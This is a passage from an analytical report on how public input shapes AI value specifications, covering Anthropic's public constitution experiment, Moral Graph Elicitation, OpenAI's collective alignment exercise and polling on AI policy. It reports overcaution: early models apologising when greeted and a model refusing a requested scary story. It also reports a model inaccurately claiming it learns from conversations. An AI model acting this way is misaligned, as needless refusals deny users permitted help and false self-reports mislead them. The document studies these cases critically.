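The result runs from 0 to 1. Polis estimates each group's share as (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2), so the share starts at one half before anyone in the group has voted on the statement. The total includes passes, so someone who passes because they aren't sure about a statement lowers its score as much as someone who disagrees.

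The researchers' cut-off for including a statement turned out to be 0.723. The table shows how four invented statements would score if about 65% of voters belonged to the larger group, as in the published chart.

| Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.7225 | Just fails |
| 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.686 | Fails |
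| 80% | 95% | 85% | 0.76 | Passes |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | Fails |

The second statement is the most popular of the four, but it fails because three in ten people in the smaller group don't agree. Small and colleagues designed the score this way to protect minorities from a "tyranny of the majority". But this gives voters unequal influence, because one person in the smaller group moves the score nearly twice as much as one person in the larger group.

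Multiplication also protects the minority less than bridging does. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) used a bridging score, which is a statement's support in the group that supports it least. On that score, the last statement in the table (80%) ranks above the second (70%). Multiplication ranks the second higher, because near-unanimous support in the larger group partly makes up for reluctance in the smaller one.

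Multiplying also lowers scores as the number of groups rises. A statement with 85% agreement in every group scores 0.72 with two groups, 0.61 with three and 0.44 with five. With five groups, it would need almost 94% agreement in each to reach 0.723. So the same public could appear to agree less just because the software divided it into more groups, and scores from different Polis conversations aren't comparable. Konya and colleagues' score is less affected, because it falls only if the extra division reveals a group that agrees less than the others.

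### How much of a score is chance

If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements would have about 139, some 90 of them from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. When 85% of 49 people agree, the usual formula for the margin of error gives:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 49) ≈ 0.10

The smaller group's true level of agreement could therefore be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. The larger group's margin of error is about 7 points. Combined, these give the score a margin of about 0.11, so a statement whose true score is 0.72 could come out at 0.62 or 0.83.

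The median statement scored 0.70, very close to the cut-off, so chance probably decided whether quite a few statements got in. This matters little for an idea that many people submitted in different words, because some version of it would have passed, but it matters more for an idea that only one person submitted.

The votes weren't spread evenly across statements. Polis shows new statements more often, and it favours statements that people tend to agree with or that help place voters on the map. Statements added early also collect more votes, so the scores of late or unpopular statements are probably less certain than these estimates suggest.

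### From 275 statements to 75 principles

The researchers based the cut-off of 0.723 on the number of ideas they wanted, not on how much agreement a rule should have. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in the 58 principles of Anthropic's own constitution, and they wanted the public's to contain the same number. They split the public statements into separate ideas, ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95. The last statement they included scored 0.723.

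They chose this length because they knew that Anthropic's training method worked with a constitution that long, and because similar lengths made for a fairer comparison of the two models. But this made the length of the public's constitution depend on the length of the company's. If Anthropic's staff had written a constitution with 60 ideas, the public's would have lost about a third of its ideas, even with the same votes.

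Three of the researchers then merged similar statements, each working independently before they agreed on a final version. For example, they reduced ten statements about objectivity to four. Without merging, an idea that many people had submitted would have influenced the model more than one that a single person had put well. Anthropic admits that merging could be a mistake, because keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

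Merging statements also lost some of what people wrote. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all" but stick to facts and keep its opinions to itself. The researchers combined this with a statement about proven facts to make a principle that favours facts over opinion and doesn't mention concern for anyone.

Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many answers could meet the original standard, but the new version favours the more respectful of two answers even when both are respectful enough.

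This rewording may have caused one odd result. Another public principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for "a very scary story about death", the model trained on the public constitution refused to write one, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution did. Whoever proposed the rule probably didn't want a chatbot to frighten people who hadn't asked for it, and voters may never have thought about people who ask for scary stories.

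The 75 principles also counted equally, so "Choose the response that is least scary" had the same standing as a principle against torture and slavery. Some principles conflict, such as one that favours going along with the user's questions "without filter" and another that rules out showing users how to harm themselves. Participants could not say which mattered more, so the model had to resolve such conflicts.

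### How the public's rules compared with the company's

Huang and colleagues labelled every principle in the two constitutions with one or two words and found that about half of the concepts overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and impartiality, and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly discouraged bad behaviour. The public's constitution had nothing similar to Anthropic's principle against giving medical advice. Readers can check these judgements against the full list in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

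Part of the overlap came from the researchers. Nine of the 21 seed statements appear almost word for word in the public constitution, and the researchers had adapted five of those nine from Anthropic's constitution. In its post, Anthropic uses one of them, a principle about respecting human rights, as an example of how the public's principles resemble its own.

Participants voted for these seeds and could have rejected them. A seed about respecting non-Western perspectives, also adapted from Anthropic's constitution, didn't get in. The agreement is therefore real, but it isn't evidence that the public would have come up with the same rules on its own.

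Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. That is hard to reconcile with Small and colleagues' finding that early statements collect more votes. More votes don't make a statement more popular, but the seeds also showed people what kind of rule to write. Huang and colleagues could have tested the seeds' influence by giving a second group different seeds.

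On the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues were also struck by how little people disagreed, and suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". This seems too hopeful, because participants were mostly voting on rules such as being friendly or telling the truth, and people usually agree about values that general. Neither the seed statement that put the common good over individual liberty nor the one that put liberty first won enough support across the groups.

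### What the trained models did

Anthropic trained two versions of a small model, one on the public constitution and one on its own, and kept everything else the same. It then compared them on standard tests and asked paid raters to chat with both models and pick the better answers. Huang and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
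| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's rules didn't make the model less capable. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn wins and losses into points. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, and the difference is only just statistically significant. The paper labels this row "Harmfulness", but according to its text, a higher rating means a less harmful model.

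The clearest difference was in social bias. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them, and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The gaps were largest for disability and physical appearance. As the researchers suggest, the principle about disability may have helped reduce bias in that category. But Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so the results don't show how much two models trained on the *same* constitution would have differed.

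Another test measured how closely the models' answers to opinion polls matched those of Americans with different politics. The public's model scored 2 to 3 points lower for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often, which is a reasonable interpretation of the public's demand for impartiality. If so, people wanted a chatbot that stays neutral rather than one that shares their views, and a model that did what they asked would score lower on this test.

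None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. The evidence for that is a set of example conversations, and two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to give a view. This difference fits the public's emphasis on facts.

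One of the public's principles favours answers showing "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model replied "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter as it saw more data. The other model answered, more accurately, that it didn't learn from its conversations. The principle may have made the public's model break another public principle, to be as truthful as possible.

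Some of the researchers' training choices may have mattered as much as the votes. For instance, they used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". If few of those prompts involved disability, the model got little training on the principle about it.

Early versions of both models were also so cautious about harm that they apologised when a user typed "hey". The researchers fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight in training, and found that the balance mattered far more than they had expected. A constitution is supposed to settle how cautious a chatbot should be, among other main things, but here the researchers settled it by adjusting a training weight that no participant had voted on.

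### Interviews instead of votes

Voting on Polis involves little deliberation. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants read each other's rules without giving reasons or hearing evidence. Their votes are therefore closer to raw than considered opinion, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion could produce a more reflective result.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that people on Polis agree on comments rather than values. Two people can have unrelated reasons for supporting the rule that an AI should "be fun". They also argue that the fourth principle in the public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", gives a model almost no guidance. Konya and colleagues object to the same principle because it leaves the model, rather than the public, to decide what counts as good.

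The criticism is fair, but some of the evidence for it is flawed. Klingefjord and colleagues list "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values the experiment found, but that statement failed for lack of support. They also use a sample conversation to show how vague the public's principles are, but that conversation relies on principles from Anthropic's own constitution.

Their alternative is Moral Graph Elicitation, which they tried with 500 Americans chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI supported the work. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete these steps:

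1. **Choose a situation.** Participants picked one of three difficult messages to a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third from someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters had used.
2. **Explain what matters.** A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider when it replied. If someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time when they had acted on that belief.
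3. **Approve a values card.** GPT-4 summarised the answers as a card with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. One such card is called "Informed Autonomy".
4. **Judge which value is wiser.** GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and judged whether the person in the story had become wiser.

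When most participants thought that moving from one value to another was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. If people judge value A wiser than B, and C wiser than A, then C's score also rises because A was judged wiser than B. A simple count of votes would lose this information.

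Participants liked the process. It produced a card for 97% of them, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair place on the graph, next to a value that others had judged wiser and another judged less wise. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two Polis discussions with similar samples, and their method scored higher than Polis on every relevant question about whether people felt the process was legitimate.

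Those results show that people felt heard, but not that the graph ranks wiser values higher. The main evidence that it does comes from the abortion question. Women who had considered an abortion expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other value, and it rose towards the top of the ranking as the researchers added more votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds people with relevant experience without anyone having to name the experts. However, the women expressed it in only 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13, and one value rising on one question could easily be a coincidence.

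Participants were as likely to choose values that came from another situation (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply well to new situations. But if a card about homework suits a question about abortion as well as a card about abortion does, the cards may be less specific than the researchers claim. Specificity was supposed to be the cards' advantage over the rules from Polis.

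The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, so participants judged a persuasive case for one side. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results. A simple test would be to write every story in both directions and show each version to half of the participants. If both groups judged the value favored by their story to be wiser, the arrows would mostly reflect how GPT-4 wrote the stories.

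Moral Graph Elicitation has some elements of deliberation. Participants must think about why they hold a view, and they see a reason for preferring someone else's. But they can't reply to that person or question an expert, and the reason comes from GPT-4 rather than from the person who holds the value. The results are closer to careful interview answers than to considered opinion. The interviews would still be more useful to a drafter than a list of rules that are easy to agree with, because a card about how to treat someone who mentions an illness could contain enough detail to write a rule from.

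Konya and colleagues divided the work between the public and experts. About 600 Americans helped to develop and vote on objectives for how a chatbot should handle questions about mental health, and seven mental health experts wrote rules to achieve them. Between 96% and 98% of the public supported each set of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every group the researchers checked, including groups based on religion and party. This approach avoids asking the public to predict which rules will work, but it gives the experts a good deal of power because the public never voted on the rules.

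### Has anyone released such a model?

No developer seems to have released a model trained on a constitution the public wrote. Anthropic's 2023 model was an experiment, and Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph when they published. In 2025 OpenAI consulted the public about a specification, but its own staff had written it.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, according to its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). The choice was sensible because accessibility was one of the clearest gaps the public had found in the company's rules. But Anthropic decided which of the public's 75 principles to adopt.

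In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which discusses whether the model might be conscious (Fortune, 2026). Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Experts can spot problems that 1,000 people voting on one-line rules would miss, but consulting them does not replace asking the public. The instructions in 2023 had promised participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but the one principle about disability is the only clear sign of their influence on a released model.

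## How measurement errors pass into a model's value specification

Someone drafting a value specification may decide to include every principle that most people support. If her percentages for public support are wrong, she can include a principle that most people reject.

Suppose the principle is that a chatbot should remember what users say about their health unless they object. Officials, executives and experts make up 5% of the population, and 90% of them support the principle. Only 30% of everyone else does. Support in the whole population is:

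0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30% = 33%

In the news, however, these elites supply 60% of the voices. An analyst who counts the opinions in news articles would get:

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 30% = 66%

Based on the news, the drafter would include a principle that only a third of the public supports.

If she had used a poll instead, and a flattering description of the feature added ten points, the poll would have shown about 43% support. If she had convened a mini-public, and a briefing that favoured the view of people who build chatbots raised support by 20 points, she would have got about 53%.

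| Method | Expected result | Distance from the true 33% | Margin of error, smaller sample | Margin of error, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 66% | 33 points | 2.9 points (1,000 quotations) | 0.3 points (100,000 quotations) |
| Poll | 43% | 10 points | 3.1 points (1,000 people) | 0.3 points (100,000 people) |
| Mini-public | 53% | 20 points | 15.5 points (40 people) | 3.1 points (1,000 people) |

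Larger samples shrink the margin of error but not the bias, so they can even lead to a worse decision. If 40 people chosen at random voted without the briefing, the chance of a majority for the principle would be under 1%. With the briefing, the chance is about 59% for 40 people and would be about 97% for 1,000.

The 20-point difference is an error only if the briefing misled people. If the briefing taught them something true and important, 53% may be a fair measure of considered opinion, and the drafter has to choose whether to follow that or the opinion people hold without the briefing.

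To reduce these errors, researchers have to vary whatever causes them, such as the wording of the question or the briefing. A news analyst can label each speaker as elite or not and weight the two groups by their shares of the population, which in this example would bring the result back to 33%. But that works only if the few ordinary people who appear in the news think like those who don't.

The effect of an error also depends on the threshold for including a principle. The poll overstated support by ten points, but the drafter would still have correctly left the principle out, because 43% is below half. An overstatement of that size changes a majority decision only when true support is between 40% and 50%. Since public values are those that nearly everyone endorses, she might require 80% support, which would keep this principle out whichever method she used. But a threshold that strict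 can also exclude a genuine public value. For example, a principle that 85% of people endorse would fall short if a poll understated its support by ten points.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In 2025 OpenAI tried to use public opinion to revise the Model Spec, the specification that its products follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four AI-generated replies to each, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time.

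Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the gaps concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

If the 80% counts pairs of replies, a common way to compare rankings, random guessing would score 50%. The figure also compares people with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the model apply a very different specification and measuring how far agreement falls.

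OpenAI also chose the prompts. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which released data from the same exercise, explains that they covered principles in the Spec on which people might reasonably disagree, such as showing empathy or avoiding political manipulation. Prompts based on existing rules are good for testing whether people agree with those rules but poor for finding out which rules are missing. For example, whether a chatbot may remember a user's diabetes is largely outside the Spec's scope. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) classes memory as a product feature and says that the Spec describes the model rather than the whole product.

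Each prompt also received few answers. Hitzig and colleagues kept 986 prompts, and an average of about 17 people answered each one. About a third of participants lived in the United States, so a typical prompt had answers from five or six Americans and 11 people from the other 18 countries. Even if the participants were a random sample, the margin of error for a single prompt would be about 24 percentage points. OpenAI could therefore learn very little from any one prompt, though it could learn something from patterns across many.

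### What OpenAI changed, refused and put off

OpenAI tried two ways to turn rankings into rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between people and the Spec, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and proposed changes, and a model judged whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect hints of suicide, which the automated approach missed, but no researcher could read a million people's answers that closely.

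OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's announcement by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, gives three of the outcomes.

The Spec already allowed general persuasive content, and OpenAI adopted a clarification that this includes content about any topic, politician or party, as long as it is for a broad audience. The version published in October (OpenAI, 2025) contains this change and an example in which the chatbot writes a speech supporting an election candidate.

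Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. The October version still forbids, for example, a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred the change, saying it needed more research and product work to do this safely. Within two months, the company announced that it would allow erotica for adults (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The Spec released later that month still barred the model from writing erotica in most contexts and said OpenAI was "exploring" how to allow it. It also said users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the Spec's first version in 2024, so the exercise probably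 had little to do with the decision.

Two other passages in the October version match what participants wanted. Under one, the model should respond supportively to indirect expressions of suicidal intent, and under the other it may criticise pseudoscientific practices such as conversion therapy. The exercise may have led to both, though OpenAI had other reasons to improve its rules on suicide.

OpenAI admits that it did not check the final wording with participants. This was the easiest of the exercise's faults to avoid, since OpenAI could already contact them. Someone who ranked a campaign speech above a refusal may have liked its style, or found the refusal rude, without wanting a general rule for every politician and party. Showing participants the new rule and a few of its consequences would have revealed some of these misunderstandings.

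### The follow-up

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether people's written criteria for a good answer, such as "give both sides", could predict which new replies people would prefer. They went back to 685 of the original participants and recruited 297 new ones from 31 countries. People preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. The scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking.

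This is useful evidence that the criteria capture something real, and the criteria are much easier to inspect than a ranking alone. But the follow-up tested a scoring method rather than new wording for the Spec, so nobody asked the returning participants whether OpenAI had understood them.

The scores also depend on how the researchers combined the criteria. Each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own, which nobody else saw or rated. In the fuller of two scoring methods, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts only twice as much as one rated equally highly by a single person. This helps preserve unusual ideas, but it gives someone who adds a criterion much more influence than someone who only rates the existing ones.

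The shorter method keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the result often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the practice's Islamic context, while another criterion limited it to economics unless the user asked for moral or religious commentary. The final four criteria include neither of these, but one is that the model should mention gender equality.

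### What people want by default, and what they want on request

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined how much disagreement an average can hide. They analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants had written two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave, and the researchers sorted these instructions into values.

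Respondents requested truthfulness most often (49%), followed by being helpful and friendly (23%). A specification that included only principles most respondents mentioned would have been empty.

Open answers give an incomplete picture of what people want, because people don't list everything they care about in 40 words. Only 2% asked for privacy, although over 80% of Americans endorsed it when Bozeman asked about it directly. A specification based on these open answers could easily leave out privacy, while one based on a checklist might include many values that people rarely think about. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recognise this limit and describe the answers as "top of mind". The sorting was also uncertain, as two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

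Even the participants who agreed on truth did not all mean the same thing by it. Most simply asked for facts or accuracy. Of those who said more, some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular views without "political correctness". A rule that says "be truthful" would satisfy all of them on undisputed subjects, but on disputed ones the drafter would have to choose a meaning or leave the choice to the model.

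People openly disagreed on other values. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 didn't, and 22 had mixed feelings. In a common training method, people compare pairs of replies, and software learns from their choices to give each reply a single score. If the 131 and the 76 judged the same replies, the more human-sounding ones would probably score higher, and the scores wouldn't show that a third of the 229 objected.

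Many participants had already suggested a way to reduce such conflicts. They distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do if a user asks. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Participants may have made this distinction more often because they were invited to describe different contexts. It is still useful, because two people who disagree about the default may agree that users should be able to change it.

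A specification can preserve this distinction if it has more than one kind of rule. The Model Spec gives its rules different levels of authority, so users can override many defaults but not the rule against helping with weapons. Asking the chatbot to talk like a pirate, for example, overrides the guideline against swearing. Anthropic's 2023 public constitution had only one kind of rule, so it couldn't record whether the public wanted a principle to be absolute or optional.

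Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models. Twelve included factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny and the models are old, but the finding shows how people can ask for truthful answers and still train a model to be less truthful, because they can't recognise every error when they compare replies.

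### Accurate rules that models don't follow

Even if the drafter measures opinion correctly and words the rule well, training may not teach the model to follow it. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of principle work best.

They first had a small language model choose between two replies using one principle at a time, and compared its choices with people's. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable response, matched people's choices somewhat better than negative ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. The odds of a match were 27% higher, which at these match rates is a difference of only about six percentage points.

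They then trained a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles and had another copy of the small model judge, for each principle, whether the trained model's answers followed it better than the original's. The pattern was largely the opposite:

| Principle | Share of comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| Avoiding aggression | 62.7% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% |
| Respecting human rights | 34.3% |
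| Putting humanity first | 24.7% |

Eight of the ten principles the model followed best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten it followed worst were worded positively. Averaged over all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5% of comparisons, so according to this judge it followed its constitution slightly less well than before training.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models do better with clear rules about specific actions than with abstract ideals, which require more judgement. Another likely cause is the training data, which came entirely from conversations about avoiding harm. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests sees few examples of being friendly or promoting equality, and a judge may rate its refusals as cold. The judge was also a small model with only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), so its ratings of what puts humanity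 first are weak evidence. Today's best models are far more capable and may not show the same pattern.

If they do, the 2023 public constitution would be worse affected than Anthropic's own, because more of its principles encourage good behaviour instead of discouraging bad behaviour. A drafter could reduce the risk by adding specific actions to each ideal. For example, she could follow "Respect privacy" with "ask before you save a diagnosis", provided she checked that the public wanted this action too.

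Larger models don't follow their specifications perfectly either. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models from six developers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its constitution 84% of the time on average, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% and did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. OpenAI also overruled its participants in this area by refusing to loosen a rule, but that refusal protects people only as far as the model follows the rule.

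These models are no longer current, and OpenAI reports that newer ones comply better. It says a gap remains because training can lag behind changes to the Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. Developers who consult the public should therefore test the trained model on the principles people chose, then show those people some of its answers.

### Who should have the last word

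At the end of OpenAI's exercise, the company's employees decided which of the public's wishes to accept. OpenAI argues that this review is necessary because some risks don't show up in people's rankings. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they didn't have to consider what would happen if millions of people could generate personalised propaganda, or whether children might access erotica. The company also had to consider whether a model could reliably work out what a user intended.

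This argument is strong when applied to targeted propaganda. Someone who enjoys a well-tailored political message hasn't agreed to let others use the same tool on her neighbours. The harm falls on people outside the conversation, and the exercise included no questions about them. A majority can also want something that violates a minority's rights, so some check on the result seems necessary even if the measurement is perfect.

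Critics object to who performs the check. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed documents about six families of AI models and found that it was often unclear who had chosen the models' objectives, and that developers usually decided on behalf of their companies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and acceptable behaviour for people around the world.

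A company's review can bring elite overrepresentation back after a survey has removed it. Suppose the drafter in the invented example gets the correct figure of 33% from a perfect poll, then shows it to a panel of executives and experts. If 90% of them support the principle, they may find reasons to include it anyway. At OpenAI, staff from research, product, safety, legal and other teams review changes to the Spec. They know things that the public doesn't, but they all work for the company. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", so an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal protects the public or the company.

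In August, for example, OpenAI said it needed more research and product work before allowing erotica, and by mid-October it had announced that it would go ahead. The work may have gone quickly, or commercial reasons may have become more important. Participants couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't said in advance what would count as safe enough.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise in its scale of how much power an organisation gives the public. At level 1, which OpenAI's exercise fits, the public's views inform a decision, but the organisation can do what it likes. At level 2, the public produces finished rules, which take effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends them under criteria or a process set in advance. At level 3, the organisation can veto the rules only if they prove infeasible.

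Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale too quickly, because a binding decision from a poor process can be worse than none. OpenAI's exercise had about 17 people per prompt, no discussion of trade-offs and no approval of the final text, so the company was right not to treat the results as binding. But these are reasons to run a better exercise, not to leave every later decision to the company.

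Level 2 would be a reasonable next step. Before asking the public, a company could list the grounds for a veto, such as serious harm to others, illegality or a technical obstacle, and adopt everything else by default. It could let an outside body decide disputed cases. The ban on tailored propaganda would probably survive this test. A company that wanted to delay a popular change would have to name the obstacle and explain what would remove it.

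The table below lists the errors that each method tends to introduce and what they could do to rules about health and privacy.

| Method | Typical error | Resulting fault in the specification |
|---|---|---|
| News analysis | Counts the views of executives and experts as the public's | The chatbot remembers illnesses by default, although most people object |
| Opinion poll | Wording or a missing option shifts support | "Ask first" becomes the rule because nobody offered "never store" |
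| Mini-public | A slanted briefing moves most members the same way | The rule reflects the views of whoever wrote the briefing |
| AI summaries and agents | Lose hesitant or unusual views | The rule has no exception for someone who discusses PTSD in confidence |
| Public vote on principles | Moderators remove product requests, and vague statements win | "Respect privacy" passes, and the model decides what it means |
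| Ranking of replies | The company picks the prompts and infers the rule | The rule covers cases that participants never considered |
| Open answers | People mention only what is on their minds | The specification omits privacy because few people thought of it |

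## How measurement errors pass into law and policy

Legislators learn what the public wants from news coverage, polls that lobbyists give them, open consultations and panels of citizens, and each source can bring a different error into a bill. These errors are harder to fix in a statute than in a chatbot's rules, which a company can change within weeks. Correcting a statute takes another vote, and people who gained from the mistake may lobby to keep it.

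### News coverage as evidence

In the 1990s the political scientist Susan Herbst asked people who worked for the Illinois legislature how they found out what the public thought. She reported in *Reading Public Opinion* (1998) that many of them saw little value in polls, which they considered too crude for the details of a bill. They relied on the press and lobbyists, and often treated what these sources told them as public opinion.

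That habit would cause trouble with AI. García-García and colleagues found that newspapers name companies in most AI articles but hardly ever name consumer organisations, so someone who learned about chatbot memory from the press could easily mistake the industry's view of consent rules for the public's. Herbst's interviews are almost 30 years old and cover one state, so they can't show how many legislative staff still work this way.

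According to TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), California's privacy agency argued that voters did not want restrictions on AI systems. TechEquity, an advocacy group, says the agency was repeating the industry's view. The group surveyed 1,400 California adults that spring and reports that they strongly wanted protection. TechEquity also takes a side in this dispute, but a survey at least lets the agency check its impression.

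News also reaches officials as data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, consists largely of news reports that people submit and editors sort. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news articles. Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that many governments consult, used the AI Incident Database to report that incidents rose by 56% in 2024, to 233. Some of that rise is probably real, but journalists were also writing more about AI, and it's impossible to tell from the count how much of the rise came from the extra coverage.

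Harms that journalists rarely cover will seem rare to anyone who uses these databases. Suppose in one year facial recognition leads to 100 wrongful arrests, while tenant-screening software wrongly rejects 10,000 people. If journalists report half of the arrests and one in 1,000 of the rejections, the database will contain 50 arrests and 10 rejections. Arrests will look five times as common as rejections, even though rejections were 100 times as common as arrests.

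The legislator might still put arrests first because each one does more damage, but she couldn't weigh them properly with these numbers. Many of the rejected tenants won't know that software was involved, so they can't tell a reporter about it. A duty to tell people when software helps decide their application, like the one in Colorado's original law, would help. Laws that make companies report incidents can also provide some of the missing information, though California's SB 53 covers only the gravest failures of the most advanced models.

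### Two polls on one proposal

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, a move known as preemption. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 that summer. In November, when its supporters wanted to add it to the annual defence bill, both sides had polls to cite.

TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, asked registered voters to choose between two policies. In *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, reports a survey that YouGov conducted for it.

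| Sponsor | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | "A single national development policy", or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Blocking state AI regulation through the defence bill | 19% support, 57% oppose |

A campaigner could use the first poll to say that Americans want preemption, or the second to say that they reject it. But if the two samples represent the same voters, at least 28% of them would give both answers (71 + 57 − 100 = 28). These voters presumably want a national law but don't want Congress to stop their state from acting too.

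TechNet's poll made all 1,978 respondents pick one of two policies, "even if neither is exactly right", so they could not choose regulation by both the states and the federal government. That may well have been the most popular option. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from May, 73% of voters wanted both to regulate AI.

The rest of TechNet's questionnaire was also worded in favor of a national policy. After respondents had made their choice, it told them that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. The headline of TechNet's *New Poll* reported 75% support for a national policy rather than 71%. In June, TechNet had reported 76% support "after learning about" AI development laws, so the extra four points in November may also have come from what respondents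 read before answering.

The opponents' wording was also flawed. The Institute for Family Studies would count people as opponents even if they favoured a single national standard and objected only to slipping it into a military spending bill. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, found that 81% of voters agreed with the slogan "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but only 59% opposed the ten-year ban itself when the same poll asked about it. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans before asking whether Democratic leaders should support it. The answers must partly reflect respondents' opinions of Trump.

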